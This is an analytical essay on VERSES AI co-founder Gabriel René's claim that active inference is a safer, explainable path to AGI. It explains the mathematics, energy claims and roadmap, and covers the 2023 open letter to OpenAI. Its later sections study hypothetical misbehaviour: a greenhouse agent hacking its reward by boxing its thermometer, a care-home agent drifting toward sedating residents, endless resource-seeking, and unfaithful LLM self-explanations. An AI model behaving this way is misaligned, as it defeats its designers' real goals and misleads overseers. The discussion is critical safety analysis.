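# Gabriel René's case for active inference as a safer, explainable path to AGI

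## René, VERSES and how active inference works

Gabriel René is a technology entrepreneur who co-founded the company VERSES AI with Dan Mapes and ran it until February 2026, when both founders resigned, according to VERSES (2026). He argued that active inference, a neuroscience theory of how living things perceive, learn and act, is the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. According to the author biography in AbeBooks' *Gabriel René*, he has 25 years of experience in technology, telecoms and media, and has run a non-profit foundation for the "Spatial Web", a set of open standards for describing places, things and agents. Mapes became president of VERSES in September 2018, according to his profile on Icebreaker Labs. The company's shares began trading in Canada on 28 June 2022, according to VERSES's *Form 10-Q* (2026), and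 its main product, Genius, a platform for building active-inference agents, came out in April 2025. VERSES was never a large company, with around 100 employees and $65 million raised as of March 2024, according to Axios' *The road map to AI's next level could be nature* (2024).

Karl Friston, who originated active inference, became VERSES's chief scientist in December 2022. He is a neuroscientist at University College London and, as the Fields Institute's *Distinguished Lecture Series* notes, the inventor of several widely used methods for analysing brain scans. VERSES (2022) said in a press release that it appointed him because active inference was to be central to its research, and that his first task was to write a white paper with a roadmap to AGI. René added that it was "only fitting" for the theory's originator to see it through to commercial products. VERSES later traced its interest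 in Friston to a 2018 cover story in *Wired*. Before he brought his theory of intelligent agents to the company, it had talked mostly about the network between them. Its flagship at the time was KOSM, a "network operating system" on open standards.

René's quarrel was with deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks by adjusting their numerical weights, and above all with large language models (LLMs), the deep-learning systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn to predict text. He made four claims for active-inference agents in VERSES's *Letter from the CEO*, which he signed:

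- They are transparent, in that people can audit and understand how an agent reaches a decision.
- They are adaptive, in that an agent goes on learning in real time while it works.
- They are energy-efficient, because they match deep learning with orders of magnitude less data and computing power.
- They are controllable, because people can build governance into them by design instead of adding it afterwards.

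Whether any of this follows from the theory depends on how the theory works.

### The model, surprise and free energy

An active-inference agent carries a generative model: explicit probabilities for how hidden states of the world produce what the agent observes. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, write it as a product of two factors:

P(o, s) = P(o | s) × P(s)

Here s is a hidden state and o is an observation. For a delivery robot, s might be whether a corridor is blocked, and o whether the robot arrives late. P(s) is the robot's belief about the corridor before it sets out, and P(o | s) is how likely the robot is to be late when the corridor is blocked and when it is clear. In this literature, a "belief" is just a probability.

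The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability, −ln P(o). Suppose the robot gives the corridor a 20% chance of being blocked, and expects to be late 90% of the time if it is blocked and 10% of the time if it is clear. The probability of arriving late is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the surprise of arriving late is 1.347. With two hidden states this is easy arithmetic. A realistic model has far too many combinations of states for an agent to add them all up, so the agent works with an approximate belief, Q(s), and minimises variational free energy, a computable quantity that never falls below surprise:

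F = complexity − accuracy = D<sub>KL</sub>[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E<sub>Q</sub>[ln P(o | s)]

Complexity measures how far the new belief has moved from the old one. Accuracy measures how well the new belief accounts for what happened. When the robot arrives late, it could respond in several ways:

| Belief that the corridor is blocked | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20% | 0 | −1.863 | 1.863 |
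| Moves to 69% | 0.566 | −0.781 | 1.347 |
| Jumps to 100% | 1.609 | −0.105 | 1.715 |

In this example, free energy is lowest at a belief of 69%, the answer Bayes' rule gives, where it exactly equals surprise. It is higher for leaping to certainty and highest for ignoring the evidence. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2024), a white paper with René as the last-named author, applies the same measure to everything an agent does. Perception adjusts beliefs about the current state, learning adjusts the probabilities in the model, and action changes the world so that observations fit the model better.

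The method rests on a much broader thesis, Friston's free energy principle, which holds that one can describe any system that persists as minimising surprise under a model of its surroundings. Being out of water, for example, is a surprising state for a fish, and the fish will not survive it for long. *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues, 2023), which René co-authored, concedes that the logic strictly runs the other way, since one can always read whatever survives as minimising free energy. That makes the principle hard to test. Wolfgang Stegemann, a commenter on The Brains Blog's *AI and Agency*, objected that Friston frames it as unfalsifiable, on a par with Hamilton's principle of stationary action in physics. Physicists test the particular models they build with Hamilton's principle rather than the principle itself,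 so the comparison is less damning than it sounds. But Friston and colleagues apply their account at every scale "from rocks to rockstars", and a principle that covers rocks cannot show that one way of building AI is safer than another, so René's evidence for that has to come from the agents themselves.

The neuroscience is also less settled than the company suggests. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on the alignment of complex systems, says in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (Filan, 2024) that few neuroscientists now dispute that brains predict their sensory inputs. The further claim that the same equations govern action has strong proponents and many doubters. Kulveit is sympathetic to the project and compares its mathematics to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, because it has competing formulations and nobody is sure whether they are equivalent.

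### Goals, plans and rival methods

A system that only minimised surprise would have no reason to deliver parcels. Kulveit pointed out that it would explore a little and then make its surroundings more predictable. Active inference supplies goals through prior preferences, the probabilities an agent assigns to outcomes in advance. In his example of body temperature, evolution fixed the expectation of a warm body, so a person who gets cold cannot simply revise the expectation and has to act, for example by fetching a jacket. This is homeostasis, keeping certain quantities within a viable range. Punctual delivery works the same way in the theory, because the agent "expects" to be on time and acts to make the expectation true.

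To choose between plans, the agent gives each one a score called expected free energy, G, where lower is better:

G = −(expected information gain) − (expected log preference)

Expected information gain is how much the agent expects to learn about hidden states from the plan's outcomes. Expected log preference is the average logarithm of the probabilities it assigned in advance to those outcomes, so a plan that may end badly scores poorly. The agent must calculate both quantities for every plan it considers. A robot with four possible moves that looks four steps ahead has 256 plans to compare, and one that looks ten steps ahead has more than a million. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge the computational burden and drop plans that become very implausible, but this growth is still relevant to claims about efficiency.

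Reinforcement learning, the family of methods that trains agents by trial and error, has a different but related objective. It maximises summed reward, where reward is a number attached to outcomes. *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (2021) equates expected log preference with expected reward and identifies the information term as the difference between the methods. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021) describes that term as an intrinsic curiosity. Sajid and colleagues tested its effect by removing the reward from FrozenLake, a small grid game. Their active-inference agent kept exploring to improve its model, while an agent using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, did not. A third agent, which used Bayesian reinforcement learning and so also tracked its own uncertainty, sought information much as the active-inference agent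 did. Some of the exploration therefore seems to come from representing uncertainty explicitly, which is not unique to active inference.

An LLM and an active-inference agent differ in when they learn. An LLM's developers adjust its weights during training, and the weights then stay fixed in ordinary use. René told Axios that only a model able to find its mistakes and correct them by retraining in real time would count as superintelligent. In its filing, VERSES made the point more crudely by listing LLMs among processes that "rely solely on fixed rules, large amounts of historical data, or static models". That description omits what happens while an LLM is running. Filan suggested to Kulveit that each word the model produces goes back into its input and shapes the next one, which looks like a loop between action and perception. Kulveit agreed that it more or less is one and compared it to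 short-term memory, since the loop operates during use but by default doesn't change the weights. An active-inference agent can carry what it learns from one trip to the next by changing the probabilities in its model.

### A robot chooses a corridor

The delivery robot from earlier now has one parcel and a choice of two corridors. It prefers "on time" with probability 0.9 and "late" with probability 0.1. It knows that 80% of trips through corridor A are on time and that the rest are late by chance. Corridor B is new, and the robot believes that trips through it are either always on time or always late, with even odds.

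The robot would learn nothing from another trip down A, because it already knows the odds. A's score is therefore just the preference term, −(0.8 × ln 0.9 + 0.2 × ln 0.1) = 0.545. In corridor B, the robot has an even chance of being late, which raises the preference term to 1.204. But a single trip would show which of two equally likely kinds of corridor B is, an information gain of ln 2 = 0.693. Subtracting this gain gives B a score of 0.511, which is lower than A's, so the robot explores B.

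Now suppose that the designer cares more about punctuality and sets the preferences at 0.99 and 0.01.

| | Corridor A | Corridor B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 0 | 0.693 |
| G with preferences 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.545 | 0.511 |
| G with preferences 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.929 | 1.614 |

The information is worth as much as before, but lateness has become far more costly, and the robot takes A. The switch comes at a preference of about 0.91 for being on time, so the original robot was close to the edge. (Taking the lowest score is a simplification. Sajid and colleagues convert scores into probabilities, and at their formula's neutral setting the original robot would favour B by only 51 to 49.)

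A reward-maximiser might also try B. If it earns one point per punctual delivery and plans ahead, testing B is worthwhile once it has at least five trips to make, because the later benefit of finding a good corridor outweighs the risk. With only one trip left, it would take A. The active-inference robot takes B even on its last trip, when it can't use what it learns. This curiosity is useful when an agent has many trips ahead, but harder to defend when the current delivery is urgent.

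The example does support René on transparency. Anyone can see from the two terms that the robot gave up some punctuality for information, and how much. Albarracin and colleagues' main argument for generative models is that people have labelled the factors, so they can read each factor's contribution off the model's structure. That still takes some interpretation, because G can be split in more than one way. Sajid and colleagues show that it also equals the gap between predicted and preferred outcomes plus the noise that remains once the agent knows the hidden state. On that split A scores 0.044 + 0.500 and B scores 0.511 + 0, and the natural explanation becomes that the robot is avoiding a noisy corridor. Both accounts are exact. The example is also easier to read because it has only two corridors and two outcomes, all named by a person.

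The robot's behaviour also depends on numbers that somebody set. *Active Inference and Human--Computer Interaction* (2024) calls the preference prior "the key component that defines the behaviour of the agent". Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, found that researchers had given hardly any attention to how to choose it. They gave four groups of ten agents the same task, crossing a three-by-three grid, and varied only the preferences. Agents with one strongly preferred square at each step all reached the target from the eighth attempt onwards, but learned less about the grid. Agents given only the final goal failed more often, and their success rate dipped sharply around the fiftieth attempt, but they eventually discovered all six routes.

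Sajid and colleagues argue that active inference avoids the difficulty of writing a good reward function by replacing reward with beliefs about preferred outcomes. This is hard to accept because they also say that a reward function can be read as a log preference and vice versa, so a designer could choose the wrong preference as easily as the wrong reward. Their better answer is that an agent can learn its preferences from the outcomes it finds it can achieve. Torresan and colleagues treat this as an exception, since active-inference agents generally cannot learn what they should do. Learning preferences this way also has a drawback for anyone who wants control. Sajid and colleagues note that the agent may settle into a niche that looks perverse from a reinforcement-learning point of view, even one that minimises reward.

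## 2022 to mid-2023: the case for transparent and frugal agents

Friston and colleagues released *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* on 5 December 2022 and revised it in January 2024. The paper came out of Friston's first task at VERSES. All 20 authors listed an affiliation with the company, which funded the work. The paper draws on physics and biology to argue for a design for AI, and it reports no new experiment.

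When VERSES (2022) announced the paper, René said it described a path to AGI "not as a single algorithm but as an ecosystem of collective intelligence". He also wanted to extend the power to design AI "beyond those with big data to anyone with big ideas". Most of the early case is in these two remarks: many small agents could replace one large system, and they would need little data.

### Many agents with explicit beliefs

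The ecosystem would join people, sensors and specialised artificial agents that pass on what they learn. Friston and colleagues draw much of their support from examples in nature, such as a school of fish that can sense differences in light across the water that no single fish can detect. They also imagine someone locked in a dark room who feels a tail, then some legs, then a trunk, and concludes that there is an elephant. Six people spread around the room would identify it faster by calling out what they feel, but only if they all know what a trunk is and have a word for it. Artificial agents would likewise need overlapping generative models and a common message format, which VERSES hoped its Spatial Web standards would provide.

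The messages would be probabilities. The delivery robot would tell a second robot that there is a 69% probability that the corridor is blocked, and the second robot could weigh this against its own evidence. The paper separates several kinds of uncertainty. A camera image may be blurred, a clear image may be ambiguous between a duck and a rabbit, or the agent may not yet know what rabbits look like. An agent that distinguishes these can tell whether it should look again or learn more. The paper criticizes other AI systems because users have no way of knowing how confident those systems are. That is too strong for LLMs, which compute a probability for every candidate next word, although this is not the probability that the sentence is true.

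It is less clear that any of this follows from first principles. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* that the principle is too broad to settle whether a given agent learns an internal model of its surroundings. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* rejects his criticisms as invalid or weak. It also says that active inference will probably fail as a general theory of agency, but defends it as useful in the way Newtonian mechanics still is.

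Byrnes's objection seems right as far as the white paper goes. Schools of fish show that a network can be intelligent, but not that one large system can't be. Friston and colleagues also cite a proof that all "canonical" neural networks minimise free energy, and they call their approach "integrative, rather than adversarial or exclusive". If the proof holds for ordinary neural networks, VERSES's agents must differ from them in having an explicit, structured model, not in minimising free energy. René drew the contrast with deep learning more sharply than the paper he signed. Networks can also fail in their own ways. A footnote in the paper mentions simulated agents that preferred certain partners and ended up in echo chambers.

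### The timetable to AGI

The white paper ends with a roadmap that labels present-day AI, including deep learning, as S0 and sets out four stages beyond it. The January 2024 revision shortened every timeframe.

| Stage | What the agent does | Timeframe in December 2022 | Timeframe in January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, "sentient" | Updates beliefs from its senses and plans to gain information and reach preferred outcomes | 2 years | 6 months |
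| S2, "sophisticated" | Plans by asking what it will believe after it acts | 4 years | 1 year |
| S3, "sympathetic" | Takes the perspective of its users and of other agents | 8 years | 2 years |
| S4, "shared" | Forms a collective intelligence with people and other agents | 16 years | 8 years |

"Sentient" here means only "responsive to sensory impressions", and the authors say they are not claiming consciousness. They equate S2 with what popular accounts of AI call artificial general intelligence (AGI), and S4 roughly with superintelligence. Counted from publication, the timeline in the original table put AGI at December 2026, and the revised one at January 2025.

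Equating S2 with AGI is hard to defend, because S2 is defined by how an agent plans and doesn't require it to match people at most intellectual tasks. A delivery robot that planned two trips ahead, and took into account what it would know after the first, would arguably qualify even if it knew nothing beyond two corridors. Reaching S2 could therefore be a real technical result and still be very far from AGI.

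The table also rates each stage's maturity as of 2022. For S1, it lists the theory and proof of principle as "established" and deployment at scale as "provisional". For S2, the theory is established, the proof of principle provisional and deployment "aspirational". S3 and S4 have provisional theory and no proof of principle. The table does not specify whether each timeframe ends with a working demonstration, large-scale use or special hardware, so it would be difficult to hold anyone to the dates.

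The white paper *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* cites only one work for S1's provisional deployment, *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action: A Deep Learning Perspective* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022). The only route to scale it cited therefore relied on deep learning, the technology René was arguing against. VERSES's publicity was less careful. Its unsigned *Executive Summary of “Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles”*, written for general readers, says that an S1 agent's planning "enables it to solve almost any problem", a claim the white paper does not make.

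### The energy argument

René's claim that active inference saves energy has a theoretical basis in the white paper, which reasons roughly as follows:

1. An agent that minimises free energy keeps complexity low, so it moves its beliefs no further than the evidence justifies.
2. A belief has to exist in some physical medium, and Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy cost for erasing information in one. The minimum is kT ln 2 per bit, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant.
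3. Every change of belief therefore has a minimum energy cost that depends on its complexity. The Jarzynski equality, which relates the work done on a physical system to the change in its thermodynamic free energy, extends the reasoning to fast processes. The right updating scheme could reach the minimum in principle.
4. Active inference can therefore run with "biomimetic efficiency", without high-performance computing on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the work in deep learning.

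The fourth step does not follow from the other three. A lower bound is the least a task could require, and it does not determine how much a particular program uses on a particular machine.

A computer that finds a belief with lower variational free energy does not use less electricity for that reason, although the shared name "free energy" can suggest that it would. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), Friston distinguishes thermodynamic free energy, a property of a whole ensemble of particles, from variational free energy, which depends on the states of a single particle. He relates the two under certain steady-state conditions.

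When the delivery robot arrives late, it raises its belief in a blocked corridor from 20% to 69%. The complexity of that update is 0.566, or about 0.82 bits, which requires at least 2.3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules or so at room temperature. Calculating the new belief by Bayes' rule takes two multiplications, an addition and a division. *Quantum technologies need a Quantum Energy Initiative* (2021) gives the best recorded performance of a complete computer system as 40 billion arithmetic operations per joule. At that rate, the four operations would use about 10<sup>−10</sup> joules, some 40 billion times the minimum.

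If the robot had jumped to 100% instead, the theoretical minimum would have risen by about 4 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, far less than the energy used by the arithmetic. On existing computers, energy use depends on how many operations a program performs and how much data it moves. Simpler beliefs save energy only if they lead to a smaller program.

Better hardware has not closed the gap. In 2021, switching a single bit still took about 10,000 times Landauer's minimum, according to the same source, and *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) still puts modern computers many orders of magnitude above it. *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?* (2023) calls the bound "almost useless for analyzing real-world computers". A process can reach the bound only if nothing constrains how it is carried out, but real computers must finish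 in a limited time with the components they have, and each constraint increases the energy they need. Brains and cells also face constraints, so copying biology would not bring a machine down to the bound either.

*Neural dynamics under active inference* (2020) provides a better theoretical link by tying energy to the path a belief takes. An efficient system should move from its old belief to the best new one by the shortest route, and with discrete states the mathematics of free energy favours short routes. This could matter for a brain, or for a chip whose energy use depended on how far its beliefs moved, but it matters little for software on an ordinary processor, where VERSES expected to run its first agents.

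The white paper also acknowledges that probabilistic models bring "severe computational challenges". Minimising variational free energy replaces an unmanageable sum over hidden states with an optimisation problem. The paper presents this as an advantage because it allows the use of other AI researchers' optimisation techniques, but those researchers rely on GPUs to optimise at scale. A small agent can do without a GPU, but whether a large one can depends on its model and its task.

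The argument that agents could be frugal with data is stronger. An agent that scores plans by information gain will look for the observations it can learn most from, and a penalty on complexity discourages it from treating noise as a pattern. In its summary, the company promised agents that need only "small amounts of contextualized data", in a common format, with minimal training. But somebody has to supply the context and the format, so part of the saving may come from moving work from computers to people. Only measurements can show whether the total work is lower, and VERSES researchers published some for their game-playing agent AXIOM in 2025.

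### Reading an agent's reasons

On transparency, the white paper argued that people could query an explicit generative model and examine its inferences "forensically". Six months later, Albarracin and colleagues proposed an architecture based on this idea. The agent would have labelled factors that an auditor could read, and it would also track its own reasoning and report on it.

To do this, the agent uses a model with three levels. The lowest infers the state of the world and chooses outward actions. The middle level infers the agent's attention, or how much weight it gives to different evidence, and can redirect it. The top level infers whether the agent is aware of where its attention is. A delivery robot built this way could report that it took corridor B because it was relying on an old map and had paid little attention to its door sensor.

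The paper proposes this design but reports no experiment. Nobody built the agent or tested whether its reports helped auditors predict or correct what it did. VERSES (2023) nevertheless announced "breakthrough research" and quoted Albarracin as saying it "demonstrates the exciting potential of active inference". VERSES said it intended the method to be demonstrable in Genius later that year, but Genius did not come out until April 2025.

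The agent's reports are also inferences, so they can be wrong. The top level models what the lower levels are doing, just as the lowest level models the corridor. Such errors matter less if an auditor can read the lower levels directly and check the reports against them, which depends on whether the factors are readable.

An agent's hidden states are readable where a person has named them. An agent that learns its own hidden states gives them probabilities but no names. *Deconstructing Deep Active Inference* describes intensive research to scale up active inference with deep learning, and builds an agent starting from a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data such as an image into a short list of numbers. The agent can hold explicit beliefs about those numbers while nobody knows what they stand for. Friston and colleagues hope that agents will learn "disentangled" states,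 each matching one real feature of the world, which would be easier to interpret. But learning may not turn out that way, and deep learning researchers have the same hope.

Albarracin and colleagues also suggest that an LLM could put the agent's reasons into words, although they regard LLMs as black boxes. This would make the agent's reports easier to follow, but the LLM may not describe the reasoning faithfully. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. An LLM speaking for an active-inference agent could make the same kind of mistake, though a designer could check its explanation against the labelled factors.

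That work also counts against the statement in VERSES's executive summary that even experts cannot audit many large language models. Lindsey and colleagues could see the model choosing a rhyming word before it wrote the line that ended with it. But their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a short prompt could take hours of work. By 2025, researchers could read parts of an LLM's reasoning with effort, while anyone could read all of a small labelled model in minutes. VERSES overstated this gap, and the small model could do far less.

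René's case for transparency has earlier support in the work of Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argued in 2019 that people should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions and explain them afterwards. She reasoned that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, so a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. She also denied that interpretable models have to be less accurate. Three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts used. This is a good argument for models with labelled parts, but it doesn't specifically support active inference, since the three rules don't involve free energy. It is also most convincing for tables of data whose columns already mean something, whereas an AGI would also have to deal with images, speech and text.

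Even a completely transparent agent can make bad decisions. Suppose a bank's agent has a factor labelled "postcode" and has learned from past lending to reject applicants from poor districts. An auditor could see exactly what the agent was doing, which is a real advantage, but the agent would keep rejecting those applicants until someone with the authority to change it looked and objected.

Friston and colleagues accept this point. They expect explicit models to help people find and measure bias, but they say their approach "does not obviate the dangers", especially in commercial use at industrial scale, because biased data will produce biased systems whatever the technology. They conclude that technical means alone cannot solve the problem, which will probably require some mix of social policy, regulation and ethical norms. René made a similar point in a press release from VERSES (2023)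 three days before the company announced the explainability paper, saying that as AI becomes more autonomous, "the need for regulation becomes critical".

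## December 2023: the open letter to OpenAI and the claim of safety

On 19 December 2023, René addressed OpenAI's board of directors in a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times*. VERSES also put up a billboard reading "Got AGI? Would you like to?" outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, according to DailyAI's *VERSES claims AGI breakthrough in open letter to OpenAI* (2023). OpenAI's charter promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. In VERSES's *An Open Letter to the Board of Directors at OpenAI*, René argued that his company qualified.

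René began by quoting Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had spoken at Cambridge University seven weeks earlier. Asked there whether LLMs were the right approach to AGI, Altman replied, "We need another breakthrough." René wrote that VERSES had recently made one, which he believed addressed the "tractability problem" of probabilistic AI, meaning that the calculations become unmanageable as models grow. He said the resulting agents were "matching and often surpassing the performance of state-of-the-art deep learning" with orders of magnitude less data. He did not name a benchmark, give a score or describe the method. He said that the work was at an early stage and complemented LLMs, and he invited OpenAI to evaluate it.

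René also left out the charter's next sentence, in which OpenAI says that a typical trigger for the promise might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". His letter gave no probability or date. On the white paper's original timetable, the stage it equated with AGI was still three years away, too far off to meet that condition. The revised version came out 24 days after the letter and put the same stage one year away. That would have met the condition only if OpenAI accepted both the new estimate and the white paper's undemanding definition of AGI.

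### What VERSES meant by "breakthrough"

The claim was stronger in some documents than in others. In the press release that accompanied the letter, VERSES (2023) said that its agents "may soon be able to match and surpass" leading deep-learning systems, and promised validation tests in the coming months. Among the risks for investors listed in the release was that the evidence for the company's claims could "prove to be inaccurate". In his separate *Letter from the CEO*, René called the breakthrough "historic", dated it to November 2023 and said that VERSES had demonstrated agents that learn and adapt "without training".

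VERSES's unsigned follow-up essay, *The Science and Standards Behind the Breakthrough*, set out to "justify and qualify" the word "breakthrough", which it divided into three parts. The first was active inference itself, "developed to full maturity", which VERSES presented as the missing piece Altman had asked for. The second was a group of technical advances that would make the method work at scale without standard machine learning tools such as backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how to adjust a network's weights. Much of this work was "still in progress", with "promising preliminary results". The third was a set of technical standards. On this account, VERSES had a research direction it believed in and some early unpublished results, which is much less than René's letter claimed.

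VERSES also weakened its appeal to the charter by repeating the white paper's preference for a network of agents and saying that AI research should not aim for AGI in the sense of one central system. But OpenAI had promised to help a project that was close to building AGI. The main argument against LLMs had a similar problem. VERSES said that they need far more language than an infant does, which would rule them out as models of human intelligence even if they performed as well as people. That may be right about modelling people, but VERSES also says in the essay that most AI groups define AGI by its capabilities, and by that definition a system with those capabilities would count however much text it was trained on.

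Few who wrote about the letter were convinced. Wright (2023), in *Claiming 'significant breakthrough,' AI company seeks support from OpenAI*, observed that it offered few technical details. DailyAI took René to be saying that his models beat GPT-4 and Gemini, but he had named no comparison, so it was hard to be sure. On OpenAI's public forum, in *VERSES Declares Path to AGI, Now What?*, most of the anonymous users suspected hype. One said that a product demonstration would have been more persuasive than an advertisement. Another thought that Friston's reputation justified at least a one-hour pitch, which would be a small commitment for OpenAI. Several worried that any company could announce a path to AGI and demand help under OpenAI's charter.

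John, in the discussion-list thread *More about Dr. Karl Firston, Chief Scientist at Verses AI*, called VERSES's direction more promising than anything at OpenAI or Google because he thought any design that ignored neuroscience was a dead end. He was not discussing the letter and did not know whether the company would succeed. No established AI researcher seems to have assessed the letter publicly.

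OpenAI does not appear to have replied either. By March 2024, VERSES was suggesting that OpenAI had breached its charter by not engaging, Axios reported. The accusation was weak because VERSES had given OpenAI no public evidence that it was close to AGI. OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 that leave out the charter's promise, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. In *Our principles*, OpenAI describes itself as "a much larger force in the world" than it was a few years ago.

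René was no less confident in March, when he told Axios that there was "no evidence of an ability to act outside its training data" in a model like GPT-4. He compared the contest between large models and networks of small agents to "AOL versus the web", and predicted a "smartphone moment" in which a better architecture would overtake today's leaders as smartphones had overtaken Nokia and BlackBerry. These comparisons illustrate how a dominant technology can lose its position, but they are not evidence that active inference would replace large models.

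### Goals with a limit

The letter's case for safety rests largely on homeostasis. René wrote that active-inference agents have "a natural drive toward homeostasis" and seek to "harmonize with others and their environment". In a follow-up essay, VERSES developed this into an argument about goals. An agent that maximises reward may always have a reason to seek more, whereas an agent that has to keep a greenhouse at 20°C can stop heating once the greenhouse reaches that temperature. VERSES called such goals "intrinsically self-limiting".

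The mathematics partly supports this. Prior preferences are probabilities, so they must add up to one. An agent therefore cannot prefer larger harvests to smaller ones without limit, because the probabilities would add up to infinity. But a real agent's sensors have a limited range, and within that range a designer can turn any reward into a preference. Suppose the greenhouse agent can count up to 1,000 tomatoes, and its designer makes each total about 2.7 times as probable as the one below it. The logarithm of the preference then rises by one with every tomato, just as a reward of one point per tomato would, so the agent always prefers a larger harvest, up to the 1,000 tomatoes it can count.

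Friston and colleagues accept the white paper's general point. They describe Bayesian reinforcement learning as a special case of active inference, in which the agent has a very precise preference for one privileged outcome, "called reward", and only vague preferences about everything else. They favour agents that satisfy many preferences at once, but their theory also allows agents that pursue only one, so whether an agent limits itself depends on which preferences the designer chooses.

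Reinforcement learning can also have homeostatic goals. Byrnes gives the example of a lizard whose reward is warmth when it feels cold and coolness when it feels hot. It will look for a comfortable spot and stay there, which can be explained without active inference. In *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle*, he argues that engineers understand a thermostat better as a feedback controller than as a device that "predicts" a steady temperature and makes the prediction come true. He asks what would happen if two thermostats shared one heater and both had to call for heat before it came on, which is easier to answer by treating them as controllers than as devices that make predictions. Byrnes is criticising the theory, not VERSES, but if he is right, developers can get the safety benefits of homeostasis without using active inference.

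Roland Pihlakas, an AI safety researcher, has argued for homeostatic goals in AI generally. An agent with several needs, each of which it can satisfy, has to balance them and gains little by pushing any one to an extreme. This is probably the best argument for homeostasis, and it doesn't depend on active inference or anything VERSES built.

An AI with a limited goal can still have reason to pursue it indefinitely. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that has to make a million paperclips but keeps checking because it can never be quite certain it has made enough. The greenhouse agent could have the same problem. Say it prefers 20°C with probability 0.99 and any other temperature with probability 0.01, and its heater fails by chance 1% of the time. The preference term in its score is then 0.056. A backup heater that cut failures to 0.1% would lower the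 term to 0.015, and another that cut them to 0.01% would lower it to 0.011. Each extra heater helps less than the one before, but still helps. Unless the agent also has preferences about cost or side effects, it has no reason to stop adding them.

Active inference does better when the agent is unsure about a fact that its next observation will settle. If a heater either works or doesn't, and the next thermometer reading will reveal which, the information gain offsets part of the preference term. The score is then lowest when the predicted odds equal the preferred ones. An agent whose preferred odds of the right temperature are 99% would rate a 99.9% chance slightly worse, while an agent that maximised reward would always take the better odds. This is a real form of self-limitation, but an odd one, since few people would want an agent running a power station to treat one failure in a hundred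 as ideal.

Reaching the target does not satisfy the agent's curiosity either. A long-standing objection to the free energy principle is that a creature minimising only surprise would sit in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens. Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in 2012 that a creature like a person doesn't expect to live in a dark room, so being in one would surprise it. The information term in expected free energy adds a second reason to leave, but it also gives the agent a reason to keep acting after it has met its other goals. Friston and colleagues write that a truly intelligent AI "would then become curious about us". They mean this as a good thing, and it might be, but a curious agent could learn about people by asking them questions or experimenting on them.

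A designer could at least make the agent less curious. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2021), Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley, who also co-wrote the white paper, showed that curiosity does not follow from minimising free energy into the future alone. The extension they considered most natural discourages exploration. The paper does not discuss VERSES's safety claims, but it suggests that curiosity is another design choice.

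In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world, with explicit uncertainty, but would not act in it to pursue goals of its own. In active inference terms, this is close to keeping perception and learning while dropping preferences and action. Bengio was responding to the dangers of AI agents in general, not to VERSES. His system couldn't run a greenhouse by itself, whereas VERSES wanted its agents to act on their own.

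### Goals that change

Reward hacking means scoring well on a stated objective in a way its designers did not want. The greenhouse agent might do it by putting its thermometer in a small heated box. If the agent prefers a reading of 20°C, the box provides one even if the tomatoes are too cold to grow. Losing some information about the greenhouse might deter the agent, but not once it expected to learn little more.

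VERSES argued that homeostatic goals could avoid this danger because they are relative to a generative model, which can evolve, whereas a reward function is fixed. Its essay cites Joar Skalse and colleagues (2022), who study cases where doing better on a stand-in objective means doing worse on the real one. By that standard, changing the stand-in helps only if it moves closer to the real objective. If the greenhouse agent learns that a boxed thermometer is misleading but still prefers the same reading, its better model only helps it get that reading without meeting the real objective.

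The agent's preferences would also have to change, and they could change for the worse. Suppose an agent in a care home starts out preferring contented residents and judges their contentment by how quiet they are. If it learns its preferences from the outcomes it usually achieves, and sedated residents are reliably quiet, it may come to prefer sedation. Sajid and colleagues' warning about agents that settle into perverse-looking niches applies here. A designer could prevent this by fixing the preferences, but the agent would then have a fixed objective again, and VERSES's argument would no longer apply.

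Byrnes thinks the basic mistake is treating goals as a kind of expectation. He points out that people can want things they don't expect and expect things they don't want. In the discussion below *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, he adds that avoiding wishful thinking requires keeping desires separate from beliefs and updating them differently, whereas the theory mixes them together. This criticism doesn't apply to every active-inference program, since a designer can store preferences separately from the rest of the model. But it does apply to the suggestion that an agent's goals become safer by evolving along with its beliefs.

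One of the theory's defenders in the same discussion made a more concrete proposal. He feared that an agent rewarded for ending world hunger might kill everyone. He suggested instead observing how people act in some area, and what results, and training an agent to reproduce the same mix of actions and outcomes. A second agent would then aim for somewhat better outcomes while keeping to the same mix of actions, so it would have little room for anything drastic. Byrnes replied that many important human actions, such as thinking up ideas, can't be observed, and that innovation requires doing things that are not in the data. The proposal's safety comes from copying ordinary human conduct, which a designer could also try with reinforcement learning.

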